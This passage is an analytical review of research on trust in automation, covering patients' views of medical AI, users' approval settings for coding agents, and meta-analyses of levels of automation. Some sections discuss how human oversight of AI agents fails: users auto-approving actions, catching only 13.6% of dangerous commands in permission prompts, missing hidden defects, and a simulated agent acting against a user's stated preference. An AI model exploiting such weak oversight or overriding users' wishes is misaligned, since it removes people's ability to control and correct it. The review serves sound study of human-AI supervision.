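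Trust was lowest for the medium-risk result, where the symptoms were ambiguous, since mild chest discomfort could be a heart problem or heartburn. The clinician's involvement also seemed to increase trust in the tablet's result most there, by about 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 for high risk. Each average comes from only 12 ratings, and the statistical model did not test whether the clinician's effect varied with risk. But it would make sense for patients to want a second judgement most when they cannot easily check the first.

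### When the doctor and the AI disagree

Patients who learn what the AI found may discover that their doctor disagrees with it. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, 2025), 1,606 American adults imagined having a scan to screen for lung cancer. The findings appeared in their online record and in the conversation that followed. A low-risk finding was a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% chance of cancer and a recommendation to repeat the scan in six months. A medium-risk finding was a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% chance of cancer and a recommendation to have another test immediately.

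Participants chose between the later scan and the immediate test. They also rated how much they agreed with the radiologist's recommendation and how good the radiologist was. The last column below is calculated from the published shares of people who chose what the radiologist recommended.

| Finding | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Rating of the radiologist (1 to 10) | Chose the immediate test |
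|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist low, no AI | 4.57 | 7.45 | 37% |
| Radiologist low, AI low | 4.55 | 7.55 | 37% |
| Radiologist medium, AI low | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64% |
| Radiologist low, AI medium | 4.01 | 6.82 | 52% |

On average, radiologists lost approval only when their assessment was less worrying than the AI's. Their approval did not rise when the AI agreed with them or fall when they recommended more testing than it did. But when they recommended more testing, people who generally prefer more medical care approved, while people who prefer less care disapproved.

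Participants' choices of test suggest that they gave the radiologist's opinion more weight than the AI's. The last two rows describe the same pair of findings with the sources swapped. When the radiologist gave the more alarming finding, 64% chose the immediate test, compared with 52% when the AI gave it, a difference too large to be chance. This runs against Madanay's suggestion that patients may trust AI over their clinician when the AI detects something more. The AI's warning still mattered, because only 37% chose the immediate test when nobody recommended it.

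Patients would have been sensible to listen to both the radiologist and the AI. The midpoints of the two risk ranges are 1.5% for the radiologist and 10% for the AI, so a patient who trusts them equally would estimate just under 6%, which is in the range that called for an immediate test. She can therefore reject the radiologist's advice without thinking the AI is the better judge. The experiment didn't test a warning from a second radiologist, which might have reduced trust in the first radiologist just as much.

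Participants did not have to be eligible for lung screening, and smokers with more reason to fear cancer might have reacted more strongly. Whenever the AI appeared, it gave both a risk estimate and a recommendation, so the experiment does not compare stages. It still suggests that the AI's findings were an important omission from the eye-clinic stories.

### How typical these results are

In *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis*, Kuppanda, Janda and Caffery (2026) reviewed 59 studies, 48 of which reported that patients were more accepting of AI if it supported a clinician instead of deciding alone. Patients also cared about accuracy, but it did not override their wish for human involvement. Some would accept less human involvement in exchange for a shorter wait or a lower cost.

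Forty-eight studies reported the preference, but that count doesn't measure how strong it was. Researchers often asked about the preference directly, and ten of the studies adapted the same questionnaire. In 49 of the 59 studies, patients gave opinions about AI that had played no part in their care. In the other ten, patients had encountered the AI, and the five most common factors were the same in both groups of studies. This is somewhat reassuring about the use of imagined scenarios, although ten studies is a small number.

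The results from the imagined emergency department fit this pattern well. The eye clinic results need a further explanation, because a doctor remained in charge in every story, yet participants still distinguished between a description and a diagnosis.

Another large experiment found no significant difference in trust between doctors' uses of AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Average trustworthiness on a five-point scale was 3.88 when AI was not mentioned, 3.66 for administration, 3.62 for diagnosis and 3.61 for treatment. All three scores for doctors who used AI were significantly lower than the score when AI was not mentioned.

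Diagnosis and treatment correspond roughly to the analysis and decision stages, and the two differed by only 0.01 points. The margins of error make a true difference of more than about 0.15 points unlikely. But an advertisement can mention AI without explaining who looks at what and when, so readers may imagine much the same doctor whatever the AI is for. The eye-clinic stories described a consultation in which the doctor visibly did some of the work, which may be why highlighting did not lower trust there. The samples also came from different countries.

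*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes two further experiments that suggest a general reluctance about medical AI. In one, by Chen and Cui, 1,762 American adults trusted a doctor most when his description said he did not use AI, and least when it said he used it "extensively". In the other, by Longoni and colleagues, 40% of people offered a free stress assessment by a clinician signed up, compared with 26% of those offered one by a computer, although both groups saw the same accuracy figures. Doubts about accuracy are therefore probably not the only reason people avoid AI, at least when it replaces the clinician.

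### Trusting a doctor who trusts a machine

A doctor who decides how far to trust an aid needs to know how often it is right, and she can learn something about this by comparing its output with her own reading of many cases. Her patient depends on the final diagnosis, and so on how the doctor uses the aid as well as on the aid itself. With reliability *r*, over-reliance *O* and under-reliance *U* as before, and only two possible answers,

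share of correct diagnoses = *r*(1 − *U*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *O*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two doctors are each right in 92% of cases without help, and both start to use an aid that is right in 90%. The first follows 80% of its wrong suggestions and rejects 2% of its correct ones, so she is right 90.2% of the time, down from 92%. The second follows 20% of the wrong suggestions and rejects 5% of the correct ones, so she is right 93.5% of the time. A patient with the same opinion of the aid in both cases could still have good reason to want the first doctor to work without it.

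The patient cannot observe any of these rates. She sees one consultation and has to judge from signs such as whether the doctor studied the image, formed an opinion and questioned the AI's answer. This would explain why the order of events mattered so much in the eye-clinic stories. When a doctor states a diagnosis before consulting the AI, the patient has direct evidence that the doctor is not just repeating its answer.

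Patients also judge technology partly by what they already think of their doctors. *Impact of Digital Health on Patient-Provider Relationships in Respiratory Secondary Care*, a review of research on lung patients, found that patients trusted technology when they trusted their clinicians, whereas clinicians based their trust mainly on evidence. When the technology failed, patients' distrust spread to the clinicians. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, one man said he had confidence in health professionals because of good experiences with a hernia operation, a new knee joint and treatment for his shoulder. These experiences give him some reason to think that the hospital chooses its tools carefully, which in Lee and See's terms is trust based on purpose, but they are not evidence of how well software detects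 prostate cancer.

A doctor's trust in an aid and a patient's trust in the doctor can therefore move in opposite directions. A doctor who trusts a program more may check it less, which many participants in the eye-clinic experiments feared. A doctor who distrusts the program and overrules its warnings may check everything carefully, but the lung-scan experiment suggests that her patients will think less of her for overruling them.

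## AI agents: how much users let software do unaided

An AI agent can choose the steps of a job and carry them out, whereas a diagnostic aid leaves the treatment to the doctor. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. If a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, it reads her files, works out what is wrong, plans a change, edits the code and runs a test. This work covers all four stages, with the plan belonging to the decision stage and the edits to the action stage.

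### Approval settings as levels of automation

Developers can choose how much Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does without approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, which is level 5 on the older ten-level list. If a developer switches the prompts off, the agent acts and displays what it is doing. This is roughly level 7, except that she can still interrupt it. She can also let only certain commands run without approval, so the level differs from one kind of action to another.

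Some agents ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the ways to interrupt users less. A user who approves the plan and then lets the agent work keeps level 5 at the decision stage but moves to level 7 at the action stage. A single level for the whole agent would not show this difference. Feng and colleagues instead define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues tried out these roles for a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), but participants had trouble interpreting them, so the researchers switched to a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

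None of these settings changes the underlying model, so an experimenter can vary the level of automation while keeping the software the same. This was hard to do with imaging aids.

### Approving the plan, the steps or neither

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

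Three of the six plans had flaws. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it bought the euros and stopped. Participants who were allowed to edit the plan could split the step in two.

After seeing each plan, participants said whether they trusted that carrying it out would give a correct result. The trust figures below, calculated from the published calibration scores, are for the group with no involvement.

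| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no involvement | Correct result, involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% | 22% |

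This group trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones (86% and 87% on average). Across all participants, the correlation between a plan's quality and trust in it was only 0.06.

He and colleagues measured calibration as the share of cases in which a person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. It was 50% or 51% in every group, which is what someone who trusted all six plans would score. Letting people edit plans did not make them better at recognising bad ones.

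The calibration score is flawed because participants were asked about the result, but their answers were scored against the plan. Those who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated, although it usually worked. Those who trusted the Japan plan counted as calibrated, although the agent nearly always chose the wrong itinerary. When the researchers also asked about trust in the execution and scored those answers against the actual results, calibration was about 65% in all four groups. In the currency task, 52% of the people with no involvement trusted the result, which was always wrong.

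Involvement did not reliably change people's general trust in the agent either. Trust averaged 3.52 out of 5 on a questionnaire at the end. He and colleagues give no averages by group, so the direction of any small difference is unknown. People who took part in a stage became less confident about it, and involvement made the work more demanding. There was no sign that the group with no say trusted the agent least, although some researchers on cars and home assistants expected losing control to lower trust.

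The four groups got similar results overall. The agent completed 54% of tasks correctly with no user involvement, 53% when users supervised only the steps, 47% when they edited only the plans and 56% when they did both. Gains on some tasks largely cancelled out losses on others. Editing the plans fixed some currency exchanges but broke some alarm plans that had been fine. Supervising the steps helped with the trip to Japan, where the mistake came during execution.

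By 2026, agents were far more capable than this one, so the success rates are out of date. The money and flights were also imaginary. But the design is sound, and researchers could reuse it to test whether people judge a stronger agent's plans any better.

### What users of a coding agent do

Users of Claude Code work on their own projects and choose their own settings. Anthropic analysed its records of how they use it and compared people with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

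Anthropic interprets the wider permission as "a steady accumulation of trust" and the interruptions as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it benefits if people believe that experienced users supervise agents well without approving every step. It also used Claude to classify much of the data, including the reasons for interruptions. The approval and interruption rates are simple counts, but nobody asked these users how much they trusted the agent.

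### Does wider permission mean more trust?

One alternative explanation is that the mix of users changed rather than their trust. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. Such people probably differed from the typical beginner from the start. Distrustful users may also have left. If 20 of 100 new users always approve everything automatically, and 50 of the other 80 leave without changing their habits, the share who approve everything automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone trusting the agent more. Many users would have to leave to produce the whole rise this way, but fewer departures could account for part of it.

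The agent may also have improved. A user's 750th session comes months after her first and may run on a better model. Anthropic found that the longest turns nearly doubled in length between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45, but grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. This suggests better models were not the only cause of longer turns. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have intervened less because they trusted the agent more, or just because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

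Easier tasks are a less likely explanation, because Anthropic suggests that experienced users take on harder work. In agents that other developers built on its models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, though, so approving each step is more trouble.

How much users let AI agents do unaided may depend less on trust than on the trouble of approving each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports, 80 of which involved automatically approved actions, and concludes that some users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The prompts may not help much. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

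Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people check permission requests. For each of 1,053 paid testers, one of the session's permission prompts contained a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the result to support a change in its product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so careful developers might do better.

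If people catch so few dangerous commands, someone who distrusts the agent could still sensibly turn the prompts off. As with the lunch orders, asking first is worthwhile when *ecL* is greater than *h*. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that the damage costs $500 to repair, and that answering a prompt takes ten seconds of a developer's time, worth about 17 cents. If she catches every dangerous command, each prompt saves her 50 cents on average and is worth answering. If she catches 13.6%, it saves about 7 cents and is not. Her opinion of the agent is the same in both cases. What differs is how well she checks. (All these numbers except the 13.6% are invented.)

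The survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that people can give agents permission to act without trusting them. Of 203 developers who used coding agents, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. The figure was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. If people approved actions because they believed them to be safe, one would expect the figure to be lower among those who knew of a problem.

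Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review actions less before approving them, and they did not use more safeguards to compensate. This could reflect either trust or convenience, and the survey relied on developers' own accounts of their habits. But when Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them allow more autonomy, in over half of the answers they asked for agents with clear limits, or with actions they could see or undo. A developer who has backed up her files may let an agent do more because mistakes would do less damage, even if she expects just as many of them.

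By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval, so some beginners may have kept the prompts only because they had not yet looked for a way to remove them. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has set another default. In this mode, a separate program blocks actions it classifies as too risky and lets the rest proceed. A rise in automatic approval after that date may therefore result from the new default rather than from users' choices.

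### What interruptions show

Some increase in interruptions is to be expected when users stop approving each action, because they can no longer reject a bad command in advance and have to interrupt the agent instead.

A rough calculation suggests how far this goes. Let *m* be the interruption rate when the user approves each action and *a* the rate when approval is automatic. If these rates stayed constant as people gained experience, and the share of automatic approval rose from 20% to 40%, then

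0.8*m* + 0.2*a* = 5%

0.6*m* + 0.4*a* = 9%

which gives *m* = 1% and *a* = 21%. For the change of setting to explain the whole rise, people would have to interrupt 21 times as often when approval is automatic. This seems unlikely, so experienced users probably do interrupt more for other reasons, such as harder tasks or closer attention. The calculation is approximate because it treats shares of sessions as shares of turns.

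Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. According to Claude's classification, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, stopped an agent that was slow or doing too much in 17%, and already had enough help to continue alone in 7%. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% said they did so when it was about to run a risky command.

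Users who actively supervise an agent can still miss defects, so the fact that they interrupt it is weak evidence that they supervise it well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents' work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often not the ones that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

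People do seem to examine plans more critically than single commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its requests for permission. This doesn't necessarily mean that they trust its actions more than its decisions, since most commands are routine and a user may reject a good plan because she has thought of something to add. Users also know what they want from their own projects, whereas the participants in He and colleagues' study worked on tasks the researchers had chosen.

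### Changing autonomy and nothing else

To find out whether autonomy itself affects trust, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different approval settings of the same working agent and ask how much they trust it. No study published in 2026 appears to have done this with a language-model agent, though three come close.

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026) tested three versions of a system that recognises medicines and records when people take them. All three recognised medicines in the same way, but the first asked for confirmation, the second recorded the medicine automatically with an option to undo, and the third did everything automatically with no option to undo.

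| Version | Trust and reliance (1 to 5) | Autonomy and control (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Automatic, with undo | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| Fully automatic | 3.72 | 3.14 |

Trust differed significantly across the three versions, but far less than people's sense of control did. Trust was highest for the version that acted first and let people undo the action, so asking beforehand was not necessary for trust. The fully automatic version also started the recognition by itself, so the lack of an undo option may not be the only reason for its lower score. The comparison used data from 27 people with complete answers, and the trust score included whether they knew when to rely on the system.

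In a study in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), people judged simulated records of an agent that suggested an action, asked for approval or acted without asking. The results of its actions were always correct, but a single intervention against the user's stated preference sharply reduced trust. The participants were therefore reacting to whether the agent had respected the user's wishes, and they might not have minded the same action if the user had allowed it.

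In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) kept the agent and its settings the same and varied the task. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, for five tasks. They trusted it least when it wrote and sent an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5), and that was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). Some regretted handing over a task even when they rated the result a success, because the agent had acted without showing them what it was about to do.

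Trust did not fall in the same way when the agent checked which version of an assignment to submit, although the stakes were higher. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the difference to the email being irreversible and visible to someone else. The stage of automation could explain it equally well, since the agent only gave advice about the assignment but sent the email itself. An experiment could separate the two explanations by having the agent draft the email for half of the students and send it for the other half.

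## What pooled analyses find about stage, performance and trust

Most experiments on the stages of automation are small, and their results often disagree. Onnasch and colleagues therefore pooled 18 experiments from 1990 onwards, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The pool includes the icing, battlefield and control-room experiments, as well as studies of air traffic control and of people supervising drones.

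People with more automation perform better than people with less while the automation works, but worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls.

### How the experiments were combined

Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues analysed ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, starting with 0 for working by hand and 1 for the least automated aid. They then ranked the same conditions by performance, treating two conditions as tied unless the original paper had found a significant difference between them.

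Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. Take every pair of conditions. Let *C* be the number of pairs in which people did better with more automation, *D* the number in which they did worse, and *T* the number of ties. Then

tau = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D*)(*C* + *D* + *T*)).

A tau of 1 means that every step up in automation improved performance, and −1 means that every step made it worse. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and people do equally well with the first two and worse with the third. Performance is worse with the more automated aid in two of the three pairs and tied in the other, so tau is −2/√(2 × 3), or −0.82.

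| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Performance on a second task while it worked | 8 | 0.29 | 0.042 |
| Performance on a second task after it broke down | 3 | 0 | – |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

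Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what it will do next.

The benefit of automation that works properly is the best supported of these results. Twelve of the 16 experiments found it, and only one found the opposite. But some of this benefit may come from having any aid at all, because working by hand counts as the lowest rank. If people do equally well with three increasingly automated aids and worse without one, tau is 0.71, even though the extra automation in the second and third aids made no difference.

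The drawbacks are less certain. Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the *p*-values, to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for situation awareness, so neither result would be significant at the usual 5% level. A one-tailed test is defensible when nobody expects the opposite result, but Lorenz and colleagues had already argued that a high level of automation might help operators understand the situation.

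Ranks also discard the size of an effect. An experiment with only two conditions can score only −1, 0 or 1, so a half-second delay counts as much as a crash if both differences are statistically significant. The average gives each experiment equal weight, however many people took part.

### The step from analysis to decision

To find where the harms arise, Onnasch and colleagues then picked out six experiments that compared an aid for gathering or analysing information with one that selected or carried out an action. Their average tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down, compared with 0.51 and −0.34 in the whole pool. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that the harms rise sharply when automation moves from analysing information to selecting an action.

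Onnasch and colleagues explain this with a finding from memory research that people remember things better when they produce them themselves. An operator who chooses each action has to keep track of the system, so she is better prepared to take over. If breakdowns are a serious concern, they advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They do not claim that any degree of automation is free of risk, and they doubt the rule that a medium degree is best.

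The −0.90 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and their results were −0.82 and −1. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, worked on both. The other seven experiments with this measure average only −0.17.

One of the two is the first control-room experiment by Manzey and colleagues, where the loss of skill appeared between recommending an action and carrying it out, not between analysis and decision. Once the aids were gone, only the people whose aid had carried out the repairs had failed to improve at steadying the system by hand.

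The six experiments also include those by Sarter and Schroeder and by Rovira and colleagues, in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information. But results with wrong advice are not part of the −0.90, which covers only complete breakdowns, after which people must do the task by hand. The case for a boundary between analysis and decision is stronger for wrong advice than for missing advice, and it comes from the individual experiments, not the pooled figure.

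Onnasch and colleagues did not analyse trust. They mentioned excessive trust only as a possible cause of errors, and they counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. Following wrong advice is not clear evidence of trust either, because people can do it when they are not paying attention, as many did in the control-room experiments. The meta-analysis therefore gives some evidence that people cope worse when a more automated aid fails, but it cannot show that they trusted that aid more.

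### Tests with nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the pooled results may not apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of these the participants were military staff doing an unfamiliar task. When the automation worked, one of the four found that more automation helped, two found no effect and one found that it did harm. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured performance after the automation failed, and it found no effect. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but they could hardly have detected a change with so few experts in the pool.

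Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, reanalysed four studies from nuclear simulators. Two of them compared degrees of automation in software that helps operators follow a set procedure. The second also appears in Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*.

| Measure | Lumberjack prediction for more automation | First experiment | Second experiment |
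|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better | Better | Not measured |
| Performance after a failure | Worse | No effect | No effect |
| Workload | Lower | No effect | No effect |
| Situation awareness | Worse | No effect | Better |

The first experiment probably had no more than about a dozen participants, judging by the statistics. They worked alone and did not have to use the software. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them as mostly engineers on one slide and as licensed operators on another. In the second experiment, licensed crews followed procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation.

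The improvement in situation awareness is the most awkward result for the lumberjack effect, but the evidence for it is borderline (*F*(3, 63) = 2.68, *p* = 0.05). Jamieson and Skraaning give an effect size of 0.30, a partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation that goes with the degree of automation, once other known influences are set aside. The overall test implies a much smaller effect:

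partial eta squared = (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) ≈ 0.11.

The larger figure apparently comes from a narrower test for a steady trend across the four conditions, which Jamieson and Skraaning mention in a footnote.

The other two studies did not compare versions of the same aid. In one, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. Experts flagged 17 episodes in which operators had probably lost track of events. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these more closely and concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the level of automation was high throughout, so the study cannot show how operators would have done with less.

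In the other, from 1998, a team of experts had classified six scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification from records of how many automatic devices were active and for how long. They could obtain almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. This is a serious problem for ranking whole control rooms by level of automation. It matters less for comparing two versions of an aid that are identical except that one also carries out its recommendation.

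Some practitioners have had similar trouble with the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a US aviation report on airlines that had based policies on fixed levels of cockpit automation. Several airlines dropped those policies because pilots combine the autopilot's functions in ways that do not fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

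### The replies by Wickens and Kaber

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, make five criticisms of the second nuclear experiment. The most damaging is that a valve in the simulator failed to close while the procedure software kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the aid itself, for example when it stops or suggests a wrong step. If the software still works, more automation may well help an operator deal with a stuck valve, so there is little reason to expect her to do worse.

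Jamieson and Skraaning's own tables support this criticism. In 2018 they entered the experiment's performance result under routine performance and entered nothing under performance after a breakdown. In the 2020 paper, performance in the same experiment counts as performance after a breakdown.

The distinction between a sensor failure and an automation failure is not always clear in practice. In the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the automatic system worked as programmed but acted on a false sensor reading. It made little difference to the pilots which of the two had failed.

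Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of situation awareness. Operators had to say which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, but she needs to know the position when she has to take over.

The third criticism is that Jamieson and Skraaning discounted the operators' ratings. Operators reported that staying involved in the task became harder as automation increased, which the lumberjack effect predicts. The evidence for this was stronger than the evidence for better situation awareness (*F* = 5.12 against 2.68). Ratings can't replace performance measures, but these deserve some weight because they came from experts describing their own work.

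The last two criticisms concern what the experiment could detect. With eight crews, it was likely to detect a difference between two conditions only if it was very large, more than one standard deviation. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine and failure performance. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer the five criticisms and maintain their conclusion that the effect lacks support in complex work.

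David Kaber, whose article on levels of automation prompted the 2018 exchange, takes a middle position. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he accepts that the models' predictions are imprecise but wants to refine the models and keep them until researchers have something better. They reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a poor prediction, and they doubt that finer levels would predict better. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), Kaber still recommends levels and degrees of automation for early design, alongside several newer methods, and does not discuss the nuclear results. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), Wickens argues that researchers can meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others.

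Kaber and his critics judge the levels of automation by different standards. A designer can use the levels as a checklist of possible designs even if they predict performance badly, but someone who has to show that a nuclear control room is safe needs accurate predictions.

The nuclear experiments do not refute the lumberjack effect, because the better of the two did not include any failures of the aid. But Onnasch and colleagues did not establish the effect for professionals either. A fair test would give licensed crews procedure software that occasionally stops or suggests a wrong step, with the same failures at every degree of automation.

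### A pooled effect on trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) combines 164 differences in trust between conditions or groups, from 30 studies, and 63 correlations between trust and other measures, from 16 studies.

| Factors | Average difference in trust (*g*) | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Related to the person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
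| Related to the automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The statistic *g* is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. With a *g* of 0.53, a person from the more trusting group would report more trust than a person from the other group about 65% of the time. Results on environmental factors were too few to pool.

The design of a machine therefore affects trust, but the pooled figure does not show whether a later stage raises or lowers it, because it averages over different features of automation. Suppose that ten comparisons find 0.9 standard deviations more trust in a more reliable machine, and four find 0.3 less trust in a machine at a later stage. (These numbers are invented.) The average is then

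(10 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.3) / 14 ≈ 0.56,

which is close to the published figure, although the later stage lowered trust in all four comparisons.

The number of results also overstates the amount of evidence. The 164 differences come from 30 studies, an average of more than five per study. Differences from the same study often share participants, equipment and a questionnaire, so they are not independent.

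To isolate the effect of stage, a meta-analysis would have to pool only trust ratings from comparisons in which the stage changed while reliability stayed the same.

### Is trust highest at a medium level?

Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, write that Parasuraman and colleagues "reported an inverted-U relationship between trust and level of automation" in 2000, in which trust rises up to a medium level of automation and then falls. Wong and colleagues infer that clinicians will more readily rely appropriately on a system that recommends an action and waits for approval, and may distrust or reject one that decides and acts on its own.

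Parasuraman and colleagues present a design model in their 2000 paper, not an experiment on trust, so the paper is an unlikely source for an inverted-U curve. To find one, researchers would have to measure trust at three or more levels of automation and show that it rises and then falls.

The claim may come from confusion with an older idea about performance rather than trust. In the 1990s, some researchers argued that a medium level of automation best preserves people's situation awareness and their ability to take over. Onnasch and colleagues doubted this rule.

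Some experiments do find the highest average trust in the middle of the range. The three below are the clearest cases among the studies of patients and AI agents. The eye clinic figures come from the second experiment by Schaffernak and colleagues and cover doctors who viewed the images and the AI's output together.

| Experiment | Least automated | Middle | Most automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye clinic (1 to 7) | No AI: 5.17 | AI described the image: 5.51 | AI also suggested a diagnosis: 4.87 |
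| Heart-attack risk (1 to 10) | Clinician alone: 8.78 | Clinician and tablet: 9.08 | Tablet alone: 7.86 |
| Medicine records (1 to 5) | Asked for confirmation: 3.86 | Automatic, with undo: 4.00 | Fully automatic: 3.72 |

These experiments are weak evidence for a general curve. If people trusted three designs equally, the middle one would still get the highest trust score in about a third of experiments by chance. The rise from the first design to the second is also doubtful in both the heart-attack and eye-clinic research.

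The peaks also fall at very different points, from an AI that only describes an image to a system that acts first and lets the user undo the action, so a single inverted U could not fit both. In the smart-home experiment by Halvachi and colleagues, trust was highest at the lowest level of automation, which does not fit any inverted U.

If trust does peak at some level, the peak may move with reliability, as Zhou's baggage-screening ratings weakly suggested.

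The method of Onnasch and colleagues could miss an inverted U if applied to trust ratings. If trust is highest for the middle of three designs and equal for the other two, one pair of designs counts in favor of more automation and one counts against it, so tau is 0, as it would be if automation had no consistent effect. A researcher would need to test the rise and the fall separately.

Wong and colleagues' advice for clinics may still be good, because a doctor who checks a treatment before approving it can stop a mistake, whether or not the approval step raises trust.
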